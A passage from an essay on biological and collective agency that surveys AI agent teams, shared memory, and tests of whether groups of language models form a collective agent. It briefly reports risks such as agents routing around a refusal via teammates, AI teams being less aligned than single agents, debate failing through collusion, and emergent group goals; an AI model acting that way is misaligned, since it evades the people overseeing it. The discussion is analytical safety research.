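These cases support using cognitive language as a source of hypotheses. In *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, Lee similarly suggests that the value of such language may lie less in deciding whether plants really have cognition than in guiding research into what they can do and why. The cases don't support inferring that a system has a mind from the fact that a cognitive description of it was helpful.

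Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims take a position between the two camps. They compare cognition with development, which biologists also find hard to define, yet evolutionary developmental biology has made good progress in studying how development evolved. They conclude that sweeping scepticism about basal cognition may be unwarranted, but they attach a warning to each of the four promising features they find in it. The comparison is encouraging, but much of the success of evolutionary developmental biology came from finding genes such as *Pax-6* that very different animals share. Researchers in basal cognition would need comparable evidence to answer Figdor.

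### Which disagreements are about words

If two people expect the same result from every experiment, their disagreement is probably about words. Ball and DiFrisco could agree on everything that happens in the hare's brain and body and still disagree about whether to call it agency. Adams and his critics could agree on exactly how a mallow turns its leaves and still disagree about whether it has cognition.

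Word choice still matters because readers draw conclusions from it. Someone who hears that a tissue "remembers" may assume that it can also learn, or that it has experiences. Researchers can prevent this by defining which abilities the word covers, as they already do for "habituation".

Other parts of the dispute depend on evidence. Researchers have not settled whether plants combine cues in ways that simple rules cannot explain, whether bacteria and animals inherited their methods of learning from a common ancestor, or whether voltage or something else stores a flatworm's target anatomy. Levin's claim about discovery is also testable. Two teams could study the same unfamiliar tissue, one using the concepts of goals and memories and the other using only feedback and attractors. Each would record its predictions in advance, and other laboratories would check which team's were more often new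 and correct.

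## Whether an agent must maintain itself or have a single purpose

Philosophers of biology have proposed two main conditions for agency that would exclude simple feedback systems such as rock weathering. The first requires an agent to keep itself in existence by what it does, and the second requires its parts to work toward the same overall end. Agency would still be natural and come in degrees under both conditions, but they would rule out many of the collectives that the scale-free view counts as agents.

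### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from the idea, shared by most definitions, that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in some environment. The paper derives three conditions from this idea. An agent must set its own boundary with its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw it. It must be the source of its interactions with those surroundings. It must also regulate these interactions by norms that come from its own organisation, so that it can fail by its own standards as well as by ours. The paper applies these conditions to five cases.

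| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the interaction? | Norms of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tremor comes from the patient's own body but doesn't serve any of the patient's norms. Warmth is good for the kitten, but the mother supplies it. A kitten that cried until its mother came would be different, because its own action would help bring about the warmth.

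It is hard to say what makes something the source of an interaction. Supplying the energy is not essential, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. Having more influence than the environment isn't essential either, since gravity dominates a dive off a cliff as much as it dominates a fall. Barandiaran and colleagues instead require an agent to change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

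d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *S* is the agent's state, *E* is the environment's state, *Q* is the conditions that govern their interaction, and *p* is the part of *Q* that the agent can change. The asymmetry between agent and environment comes from the third equation, since the first two treat them alike. A diver changes *p* when her legs push her off the cliff, even though gravity then makes her fall.

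### How a cell keeps itself going

Organisational closure distinguishes a system from its surroundings. Each of the system's processes depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed this idea in their 2015 book *Biological Autonomy*, focusing on constraints, which channel a process without being used up in it. In a cell, for example, the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. The enzymes make the fats that repair the membrane, and help make more enzymes. These parts all wear out, so the cell lasts only as long as they keep replacing one another.

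Fulda explains in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that, on this account, the cell's goal is to maintain its organisation, and its norms are the conditions it needs to exist. A bacterium's flagella are part of the loop because they take the cell to the food it needs to build new flagella.

A thermostat corrects errors but does not maintain itself. Its sensor and switch do not make or repair each other, and warming the room does not help keep the thermostat in existence. Rock weathering does not meet this requirement either, because the rain and volcanoes would continue without it. A candle flame comes closer, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Moreno and Mossio exclude flames and hurricanes, roughly because each is a single self-sustaining pattern rather than a set of different parts that make one another.

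Fulda objects that self-maintenance is a poor account of goals. An animal that misses an insect has failed at something, but it usually goes on living. Barandiaran and colleagues can partly answer this, because they allow norms about imbalances that don't directly threaten survival, and norms that come from habits or social life. Pacific salmon are a harder case for them, since the fish swim upstream to spawn and then die. A defender could say that the salmon maintains its lineage, but then closure no longer picks out the individual fish.

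Fulda also objects that knowing how a system maintains itself doesn't tell us what it would have done in different circumstances. If a gazelle had turned left, the cheetah chasing it would have turned left too, and we credit the cheetah with a goal because of that pattern. Fulda therefore proposes identifying agents by such patterns and using closure to explain how organisms produce them. He compares agency to viscosity, which honey and water share despite their different molecules. The proposal is sensible, but it makes behaviour the test of agency again, which is closer to Levin's approach than to Moreno and Mossio's.

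### When many cells act as one

Each cell in a body has its own closure, so the body could be just a collection of small agents. *Multicellular agency* (Arnellos and Moreno, 2015) therefore requires a multicellular agent to integrate its parts through regulation. The body's activities must help build and maintain the whole, and the organisation of the whole must control those activities.

They compared four systems that move. *Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that hunts in swarms of about 100,000 cells, but each cell responds only to its immediate surroundings. *Volvox*, a ball-shaped alga with about 2,000 swimming cells, steers toward light through the fixed arrangement of those cells, with no known communication between them. A Venus flytrap can shut a trap in about a tenth of a second, but each trap works independently of the others. Only the jellyfish met their standard. Its nerves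 coordinate distant sheets of muscle and help regulate growth and regeneration, while its movements bring in the food and sensory stimulation that its nerves need.

Arnellos and Moreno think that local interactions alone are too slow and unreliable to coordinate a large repertoire of actions. Nerves can send a signal to a particular place without disturbing the body's chemistry, whereas a hormone affects every cell with the right receptor. They chose to concentrate on movement, and their claim is plausible for swimming and hunting. It may not apply to a tissue that regrows a head, because that tissue acts mainly by growing. They also call the nervous system a "regulatory center", although they accept that a jellyfish's nerves are largely distributed. If a distributed network can count as a regulatory center, the voltage pattern in a flatworm might count as one too.

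### Machines that do not maintain themselves

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the three conditions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They found it hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. None of these produces or sustains itself. The model's norms also come from outside, because engineers choose the measure of error that training reduces.

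Barandiaran and Almendros concede more about whether a model is the source of its interactions. A bare model only responds to a prompt. If engineers give it a memory, tools and a way to review its plans, it can partly change the situation it is responding to. They also argue that a model never detects its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to check. That argument is dated, since they acknowledge that developers now often build such checking into the models. Their argument about individuality is better because it doesn't depend on performance. A model could program better than any human and still rely on people to keep it running. For the same reason, learning that a model is not an agent in this sense tells us little about what it will do.

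In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue that any agency a machine appears to have belongs to the people who made it. Software can run on different hardware, whereas an organism's functions depend on its particular materials. Every organism also comes from an earlier organism. They conclude that only cells can show minimal agency. This excludes viruses, which need a host cell's organisation to do anything.

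The argument about makers is weak. Breeders shaped sheepdogs for their own purposes, but the urge to herd belongs to the dog. Soto and Sonnenschein could reply that the dog, unlike a machine, keeps itself alive. But then their objection is that machines do not maintain themselves, and it doesn't matter whether someone designed them. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept a robot that found its own power and made its own spare parts as an agent, since they think life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Soto and Sonnenschein would still object to the robot's materials.

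*A Matter of Time*, the 2026 paper that treats Markov blankets as secondary to closure, separates four properties:

- autonomy, or rebuilding the constraints that keep the system going
- goal-directedness, or favouring states that keep the system viable
- agency, or changing interactions with the environment in anticipation of possible futures
- open-endedness, or acquiring new norms and new ways of sensing and acting

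A system can have some of these properties without the others. A tissue, for instance, might have goals without being an agent. The paper criticises the 2009 definition as too permissive because flames, hurricanes and thermostats also return to stable states. This seems unfair, since the 2009 definition already requires norms that come from the system itself. The paper does add anticipation. It argues that self-maintenance produces a primitive form of it, because an organism's parts act, decay and regrow at different speeds. It is debatable whether this counts as anticipation, as it was with *E. coli*.

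### Okasha's four senses and unity of purpose

Samir Okasha approaches agency from evolutionary biology. In 2023 he distinguished four senses of the word "agent", which the examples below illustrate.

| Sense | What it requires | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The immediate cause of the behaviour is inside the system | A beating heart | A species going extinct |
| Intelligent | The system senses its environment and responds flexibly | A thermostat | A mechanical clock |
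| Rational | Its choices are consistent, as if it were maximising something | A shopper with a stable ranking of cameras | A shopper who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Intentional | It acts on beliefs, desires and intentions | A person keeping a promise | A bacterium |

Cells, immune systems and virtually all organisms are agents in the intelligent sense. Okasha thinks that autonomy distinguishes organisms from other flexible systems, and that none of the four senses of agency captures it.

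Biologists often treat an organism as if it were a rational agent trying to maximise its fitness. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha argued that this works only if the organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness.

Unity of purpose concerns why traits evolved, which can differ from what a feedback loop restores. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses plankton that change their depth each day as the light changes. The goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them fairly constant, but selection probably favoured it because it helps them avoid predators. Unity of purpose requires the evolutionary benefits of an agent's traits to serve the same end, even if its behaviours regulate different things.

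The parts of an organism don't always share a goal. Flowering plants usually inherit their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, through the seed and not the pollen. Making pollen therefore does nothing to spread mitochondrial genes, and in some plants those genes prevent it. This male sterility deprives the plant of a way to reproduce, so Okasha says it cannot be the plant's goal, though we can treat it as the goal of the mitochondrial genes. Other genes undermine the organism's unity of purpose through meiotic drive, in which they get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm. Groups face similar conflicts among their members, and Okasha counts a group as an agent only if it resembles a superorganism.

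In a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson objects that the single-purpose condition is either too strict or too vague. If a single trait that evolved for another reason destroys unity, hardly any organism is an agent. If some disunity is acceptable, it is unclear when we have to stop treating the organism as the agent and treat its genes as agents instead. In red fire ants, for example, workers that carry one variant of a gene called *Gp-9* kill queens that lack it. We could describe this equally well as the gene eliminating its rival or as the worker detecting a certain kind of queen and killing her.

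### Degrees, conflict and hybrids

Defenders of the scale-free view can draw on Wilson's objection and reply that both conditions come in degrees. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that normativity can be stronger or weaker, and *Integrating Multicellular Systems*, a later paper in Moreno and Mossio's tradition, treats bodily integration as a matter of degree. People also have conflicting desires without ceasing to be agents. Bodies contain selfish genes and sometimes tumours, so it would be inconsistent to count a body as an agent but reject a bee colony merely because some of its workers' interests conflict.

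This reply counts against a sharp line, but some systems still fail outright. A thermostat, for example, does not maintain itself at all.

Levin's hybrids make it harder to distinguish things that make themselves from things that people make. If a laboratory connects living neurons to a robot, the neurons repair themselves but the wheels do not. We can still apply the self-maintenance condition by asking whether the robot's movements help keep the neurons alive. They would if the robot had to fetch the nutrients, but not if a technician feeds the neurons regardless. Xenobots raise the same issue, although they consist entirely of living cells. They live on yolk stored in those cells, so their swimming normally does little to keep them alive, and they do not meet the condition.

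Unity of purpose is harder to apply to hybrids. Selection never favoured xenobots, so a xenobot's traits did not evolve together toward an overall goal. A defender of the condition could instead look at whether a xenobot's parts now work toward the same state. This version could be applied to engineered systems, but it would be a different condition from Okasha's.

### From a cell to a forest

The conditions give different results at different levels.

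| System | Does it maintain itself? | Does regulation integrate it? | Do its parts share one purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-living cell | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though some genes may spread at its expense |
| Tissue in a body | Only with supplies from the rest of the body | Partly, with help from the body's nerves and hormones | Yes, but the purpose is the whole animal's |
| Honeybee colony | Largely | Only through interactions between bees | Largely |
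| Forest | Weakly | No | No |

The colony's workers keep the developing young at about 35 °C by shivering when the nest is cold and fanning when it is hot. If they fail, the young die and the colony loses its next workers, so the norm of holding this temperature belongs to the colony. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk points out that the three conditions of 2009 do not mention being alive, and argues that some groups could qualify as autonomous agents under them. The colony would probably fail Arnellos and Moreno's stricter test, though, because it has nothing comparable to a nervous system.

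In a forest, trees feed fungi and fungi supply trees with minerals, so they partly depend on each other. But many of the species could live elsewhere, and each has its own evolutionary interests. Soto and Sonnenschein similarly hold that ecosystems contain agents but are not agents themselves.

Whether requiring self-maintenance restores a privileged level depends on the version of the requirement. Soto and Sonnenschein privilege the cell, while Arnellos and Moreno favour single cells and animals with nervous systems. Barandiaran and colleagues privilege none of these and expect most natural agents to involve several nested levels, including metabolism, the immune system, the nervous system and social life. Their version is compatible with the scale-free view, provided that a level counts only if it meets the criteria for agency.

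If agency requires unity of purpose, the agent can be a gene, an organism or a colony, but the requirement tends to favour one of them in any particular case. A liver cell's traits evolved because they helped the whole animal, so the cell has no separate purpose in Okasha's sense. The requirement doesn't privilege any level in advance, but it makes agents inside other agents harder to find.

Half a flatworm meets both conditions better than an ordinary tissue does. It keeps itself alive, has nerves and can become a whole worm, which makes it more like an injured organism than a patch of skin. So even if it is an agent, that would be weak evidence that the tissues of an intact animal are agents too.

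## What could bind AI agents into a larger agent

A group of AI agents depends on people for electricity and hardware, so for now it fails the condition of self-maintenance. It could still have goals in the cybernetic sense if something bound its members together. Most AI agents today are language models that a program runs in a loop so they can use tools, receive the results and choose their next step. Engineers already connect such agents in ways that resemble some links between cells.

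### Shared memory and its authors

On Levin's account, gap junctions merge cells' memories because the signals passing through them carry no sign of where they came from. The AI counterpart would be a shared notebook with unsigned entries. The group could then use experience spread across several members. If one agent notes that it changed a setting and another notes that the login page has failed, a third can read both notes and connect the two events, somewhat as a rat connects what happens to its paw with what happens in its gut.

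But the third agent could make the same connection if the notes were signed. Agents that understand language can combine other agents' reports and still know who wrote each one, so they don't need to lose track of the source as cells do. One agent also holds the connection, so it is not a memory that only the group has.

Existing multi-agent systems tend to keep the sender's name on each message. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams, an experimental feature that users can switch on in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. One session of the Claude model acts as the lead and starts others as teammates. They share a task list, and each has a mailbox file where the others can send messages. The program marks these messages as coming from another Claude session rather than the user, so a teammate cannot give consent on the user's behalf or get round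 a refusal by passing the request to another teammate. These rules strengthen the boundaries between agents, the opposite effect to that of a gap junction between cells.

The labels cover only messages. Anthropic also suggests having five agent teammates argue about the cause of a bug and record their consensus in a document. Readers of the document will know who thought of what only if the agents wrote that down.

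Xu (2026), in *Mesh Memory Protocol*, describes a more thorough way to record sources. Each claim that an agent shares has its own key and lists the keys of the claims it derives from. An agent that accepts a claim stores only its own version of it, which Xu calls a remix, with a pointer to the original. Suppose agent A shares claim *a*, B remixes it as *b*, and C remixes that as *c*. Then

ancestors(*c*) = {*a*, *b*}

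If *c* reaches A, the software finds *a* among the keys A has produced and identifies *c* as an echo. Without this check, A might mistake its own idea for independent support.

Xu, whose one-person company develops the protocol, used it for three Claude sessions that generated and checked training data. When the generating session proposed a new validation method, the reviewing session agreed, but a third session halted the change because it broke a plan the agents had to follow. The reviewer reread the plan and withdrew its agreement, and no human had to intervene. This looks like error correction by a group, but Xu did not compare it with a team that lacked the protocol, and accepts that three agents could manage a limited task with ordinary messages. The record-keeping also had a bug, which Xu has since fixed, that listed a claim as its own parent in a sample record Xu prints.

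A more basic limit is that all three sessions ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. If that model is wrong about something, two sessions can make the same mistake separately. Neither claim would have the other as an ancestor, so they would look like independent findings.

### Copies that act alike

Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds, so they may well behave alike. In Claude Code, for example, teammates run on the lead's model by default and load the same project instructions, although they don't receive the lead's conversation history. But sharing weights doesn't make copies coupled, because coupling requires that they influence one another. If two copies are not coupled, then once we know everything they have in common, including the weights and the prompt, seeing one copy's answer doesn't help us predict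 the other's. We can test for coupling by changing what one copy reads and checking whether the other behaves differently.

Identical weights don't guarantee a common goal. Two copies of a model will haggle if one is told to buy at a low price and the other to sell at a high one. Similarity can also make a team worse at catching its own errors. Suppose a programming agent and a reviewing agent each miss 20% of bugs. If their misses are independent, 4% of bugs get past both. If they miss the same bugs, 20% get past both, and the reviewer catches nothing the programmer missed.

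Copies of an AI agent might sometimes coordinate without any contact. If ten copies all know that they have the same goal and reason in the same way, each could work out which tenth of the job to do. The result would look like teamwork, but if one copy crashed, the other nine would not know, and its share would stay undone. Members of a bound group could notice the gap and fill it.

### A common reward or error signal

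When cells share stress, one cell's error becomes a problem for its neighbours, which then make way for that cell. The closest equivalent in a team of programming agents is a set of automatic tests that every agent can see. If one agent's change breaks a test, another may see the failure and alter its own code to repair the program. The team could then restore a working program even if no agent understood all of it. However, whoever wrote the tests set the target, just as researchers chose the smiling face in the stress-sharing simulation.

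A common reward can bind agents more deeply during training, because it changes their weights. Its effect depends on how the designers divide it. Suppose an agent can use 1 unit of effort to add 5 units to the total of a ten-member team. If the members split the total equally, the agent gains 0.5 and loses 1, so training discourages the effort. If the designers credit every member with the whole total, the agent gains 5 and loses 1, so training encourages it. Full credit aligns each agent's interests with the team's, roughly as close relatedness does for cells. But it doesn't show who earned the reward, so an idle member's score rises with everyone else's.

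*Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a different arrangement, which researchers there have tried on problems in mathematics, finance and computer hardware design. Agents bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialise. The money gives each agent a reason to do what the task needs, but each has its own gains and losses, so the arrangement is more like a market than a tissue whose cells share stress.

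### A coordinator that assigns the work

A coordinator sends out tasks and collects results. In agent teams, the lead divides the project into tasks and assigns them, or teammates claim the next free one. A file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task, and a task that depends on another can't be claimed until that one is complete. Dividing the work this way lets the team handle more material than fits in one agent's context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once.

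A coordinator makes it harder to tell whose goal the group is pursuing. The coordinator might have the goal and use its teammates as tools, as a person uses a search engine. The design of agent teams fits this reading because nobody can transfer leadership, teammates can't form their own teams, and the team lasts only as long as the coordinator's session. By contrast, a honeybee swarm doesn't depend on any particular scout.

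The lead's control is looser than the design suggests, though. When a teammate submits a plan, Claude Code approves it without the lead reviewing it. Anthropic also warns that leads sometimes do the work themselves instead of waiting for teammates, or stop before the team has finished. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which holds up the tasks that depend on it.

### Members that can stop, restart and work alone

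AI agents can be separated from one another much more easily than cells can. A user can stop a teammate by pressing one key, and a later message from the lead can restart it with its saved conversation. Engineers can copy an agent together with its memory, producing two members with the same past. If someone disconnects a whole team, each member can still work alone, whereas most of a flatworm's cells would soon die if separated.

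An AI agent may also be as capable as the team it belongs to. In Levin's account, cells that join a tissue come to pursue much larger goals, such as building a limb. But a single AI agent can plan a software project on its own, and it can represent a goal such as stabilising world food prices just as well as a thousand copies of it can. Joining a team gives it more working time and memory, but not obviously a larger goal. So the scale-free view loses one of its usual signs that a new agent has formed, namely a goal too large for any member to represent.

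### How often teams fail

In a tightly bound group, members should rarely ignore or misunderstand one another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) tested how far this holds for seven popular systems of language-model agents. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, and the systems often did little better than a single agent. Six human experts helped the researchers sort the failures into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, misalignment between agents (such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for missing information), and weak checking of results.

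*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) recounted their published data, which contain records of 1,642 runs. Misalignment between agents occurred in 53.3% of the runs, and 75.3% had a failure of some type. These figures don't mean that most exchanges go wrong. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, 62.1% of runs had misalignment, but a typical run included 14 handoffs from one agent to another. If each handoff independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one failure is

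1 − *q*¹⁴

which is 62% when *q* is 0.933. The paper's own estimates of *q* for two systems are 0.933 and 0.946. A team can therefore handle more than nine handoffs in ten correctly and still go wrong in most of its runs.

Cemri and colleagues' data come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which newer models have long since surpassed. Later collections add less than readers might expect from their dates. *MASIF* (2026) covers 1,828 runs, but 1,048 of them come from Cemri and colleagues' data, and the other 780 used GPT-4o-mini or a small open model, Qwen3-8b. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often communication succeeds.

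*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), in which agents could consult stronger models, provides more direct evidence of weak binding. The main errors in the failed runs were ignored input and faulty checking. On software tasks, agents often received advice but did not act on it when the decision to consult was not their own.

Other failures occur when agents influence each other too much. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimate the probability of events. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence became confident because none checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These are single cases, but they resemble the "homogenous soup" that Levin expects when cells share too much.

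Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, gave 12 tasks to simulated consultancies and software teams. The teams produced more useful solutions than single models did, but were less aligned with what people want. A group can therefore behave differently from its members. This doesn't necessarily mean that the group has its own goal, because harm can also result when each agent does its assigned part and none takes responsibility for the whole.

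### The scale-free picture in AI research

Few researchers apply the scale-free picture to AI. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, part of a survey of AI safety research, puts most of them in a group with an estimated five to ten full-time workers.

In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory of agents made of agents, like the one game theory provided for conflict and cooperation. It would represent a company and its employees as the same type of object and describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense. Kulveit calls the whole a superagent. He usually counts a group as one if it is useful to treat it as having beliefs and goals, but he admits that he has no satisfactory answer to what separates a real superagent from "a bunch of agents hanging out together". He also points out that the whole need not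 be more powerful than its parts. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, is a weak superagent with much more capable members, which makes it a better comparison for AI teams than a body is.

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, argued in 2025 that a scale-free theory also has to explain conflict inside an agent. The standard way to merge two agents gives the whole a weighted average of their goals. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much of a cake as possible, *x* is Alice's share, and *w* is the weight on her goal. The merged agent maximises

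*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)

Alice gets the whole cake if *w* is more than ½, and Bob gets it if *w* is less. At exactly ½, the merged agent is indifferent to how they divide the cake, so no value of *w* makes it prefer a fair split. Ngo suggests that agents should instead agree on a procedure that each does best by following, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose. This could bind AI agents that have different goals and no common reward. But Ngo accepts that such a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, in which case it would bind a group without making it an agent in his sense.

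Emmett Shear, who founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly chief executive of OpenAI, is trying to build technology based on this idea. Softmax's *Who we are* defines his company's approach, "organic alignment", as the claim that the kinds of agents that stay aligned with people are the kinds that stay aligned with each other. According to the investment firm a16z, Shear thinks that controlling AI is the wrong aim and that AI should learn to care about people, and he is studying this with simulations of many agents. In The Trajectory's podcast interview *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, he compares human-level AI to a new type of cell. But the cells of a healthy body cooperate closely with one another and kill many of the microbes that enter it, so good relations among AI agents would protect people only if the agents treated people as part of the same body.

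Pezzulo and Levin want engineers to build machines from parts that have some autonomy, like the parts of a body. They cite tadpoles with eyes on their tails. The eyes connect to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpoles can use them to learn. An AI team with similar flexibility would keep working after someone rearranged its members' connections. Pezzulo and Levin disclose that Levin's laboratory receives research funding from a company that plans to work on AI inspired by biology.

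Solé and colleagues, including Levin, take a broader approach and map possible kinds of cognition, including partnerships between people and AI. They describe the partners as tightly coupled but distinct agencies, and suggest that empty regions of their maps may point to designs nobody has tried. But the distances on their map of systems without neurons are not measurements, so researchers can use it to decide where to look but not to predict what they will find.

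The biological analogy has so far led to few predictions about AI teams. Cemri and colleagues found their 14 types of failure by studying records of agents' actions, and the file locks in agent teams are a standard software engineering tool. An office is in many ways a closer comparison than a tissue, because its workers use language, know who told them what, and can often do one another's jobs. Defenders of the analogy can reply that few people have worked on it and that capable AI teams are new. The analogy also suggests at least one prediction that the office comparison does not, that removing writers' names from a shared memory should make a team act more like a single agent. If removing the names only made agents repeat one another's mistakes, gap junctions would be a poor guide to binding them.

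## Testing whether an AI collective has goals of its own

Researchers need a way to measure how much a group acts like a single agent before they can test whether unsigned notes make a team act more like one. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask whether a model that treats the group as one rational agent predicts what the group does when somebody interferes with it. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks whether the group's behaviour contains information that its members' separate behaviour does not. Both methods are relevant to the safety worry that simple AI systems could accidentally form a larger agent with goals that none of them has.

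### When a one-agent model predicts the group

A causal game is a diagram of who makes each decision, what each decision affects, and the quantity each decision-maker tries to maximise, called its utility. Jørgensen and colleagues use a version that also records how each decision rule responds to changes elsewhere in the game, such as different payoffs. A decision belongs to an agent if there is a utility function for which its rule is the best available, whatever the rest of the game is like.

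An abstraction replaces a detailed model with a coarser one. It is valid if the coarse model gives the right answer after any intervention that it can represent:

*P*(detailed outcome, simplified | intervention) = *P*(coarse outcome | translated intervention)

A group is a collective agent if a valid coarse model represents it as a single agent. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, except that the model's predictions must remain correct under interventions.

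The main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for machines that learn from rewards. The actor chooses whichever action the critic scores highest, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately, so neither tries to obtain the reward. Suppose action A earns a reward 30% of the time and action B 60%. An accurate critic scores them 0.3 and 0.6, and the actor chooses B. If an experimenter raises A's rate to 80%, the critic raises A's score and the actor switches to A. A model that treats the system as one reward-maximising agent predicts both choices, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a valid abstraction.

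This is a clear case of a goal that belongs to a whole but to neither of its parts. However, nothing in the coarse model corresponds to the critic, so the proof doesn't cover damage to the critic. If someone froze the critic's scores at 0.3 and 0.6, the actor would keep choosing B even after A became the better action.

### Trivial and non-trivial agents

The definition of an agent is too broad because it allows a constant utility function. All outcomes are then equally good, so anything a system does is the best it can do, and even a stone lying in a field would be a rational agent. Describing a system this way is never wrong, but it doesn't help predict what the system will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its decision rule changes in response to some change elsewhere, which excludes the stone.

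Requiring non-trivial agency also excludes an ordinary thermostat, which would still switch the heater on in the cold if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The requirement is therefore stricter than having a goal in the cybernetic sense. It doesn't close the loophole completely, though, because the rule has to change but doesn't have to change for a good reason. A device that changed its rule haphazardly would still be a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function. A researcher should therefore also require a utility function that rules out some of the things the group could have done.

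Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if no member's decision rule ever responds to changes elsewhere, the group cannot be a non-trivial agent in a coarse model that keeps every detail the decision depends on. This theorem does not exclude groups of language models, because language models can change their approach in response to information that the payoffs have changed.

A group can fail the test even when its members have identical interests. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each earns 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If they have settled on 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there, whereas a single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1. If each agent assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, both would pick 1 and the pair would pass. A common reward is therefore not enough to make a collective agent, because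 the result also depends on how the members reason.

In other cases the test is too easy to pass. For example, two agents might work on unrelated puzzles, each with one best answer. A single agent that wanted the highest total score would give the same two answers, and would still do so if an experimenter changed either puzzle. The pair therefore passes, although nothing connects its members. The one-agent model may be no simpler than the original, since it needs both agents' goals, but the formal definition doesn't limit how complicated the group's utility can be.

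### Five countries and three ways to vote

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried the method on a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world's, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. The researchers lowered *a* by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They then asked whether a model with five agents, one per country, could predict the new pollution levels. A neural network learned from 1,000 such changes how to translate citizens' preferences into a country's, and the researchers tested it on 500 more. The baseline assumed that the changes had no effect.

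| Voting procedure | How the country decides | Error of the agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | Payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The VCG result is true by construction, because the citizens' utilities add up to a formula of the same form as the country's. The small error comes from imperfect training. The median voting result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. Under the random dictator, each decision is rational for somebody, but the country's goal changes with every draw, and no model could predict who would be drawn. The same citizens can therefore behave much like an agent under one procedure and not under another.

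The baseline is weak, though, because the researchers did not test a network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, and it might have done just as well. They also have not applied the method to language models yet. One use they suggest is checking debate, a safety technique in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Debate could fail if the two systems worked together. Checking for this may be difficult in practice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites Rajcic and Søgaard's argument that inferring goals from behaviour works less well when goals are coarse or several agents interact.

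### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl tested language models directly with a guessing game. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 127. If all ten agents reason alike, they may guess 12 (a total of 120), then 13 (a total of 130), and alternate forever. To succeed, they have to make different guesses. For instance, seven could guess 13 and three could guess 12.

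Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended repeatedly guessing the middle of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented character, such as a quantum computing engineer. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

One measure of synergy, which Riedl calls the practical criterion, is

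*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

where *V* is the difference between the group's total and the target, *X*ₖ is how far agent *k*'s guess is from an equal share of the target, *t* is the round, and *I* is mutual information. If *S* is positive, the group's total reveals more about the next total than the separate guesses do when we add up what each reveals.

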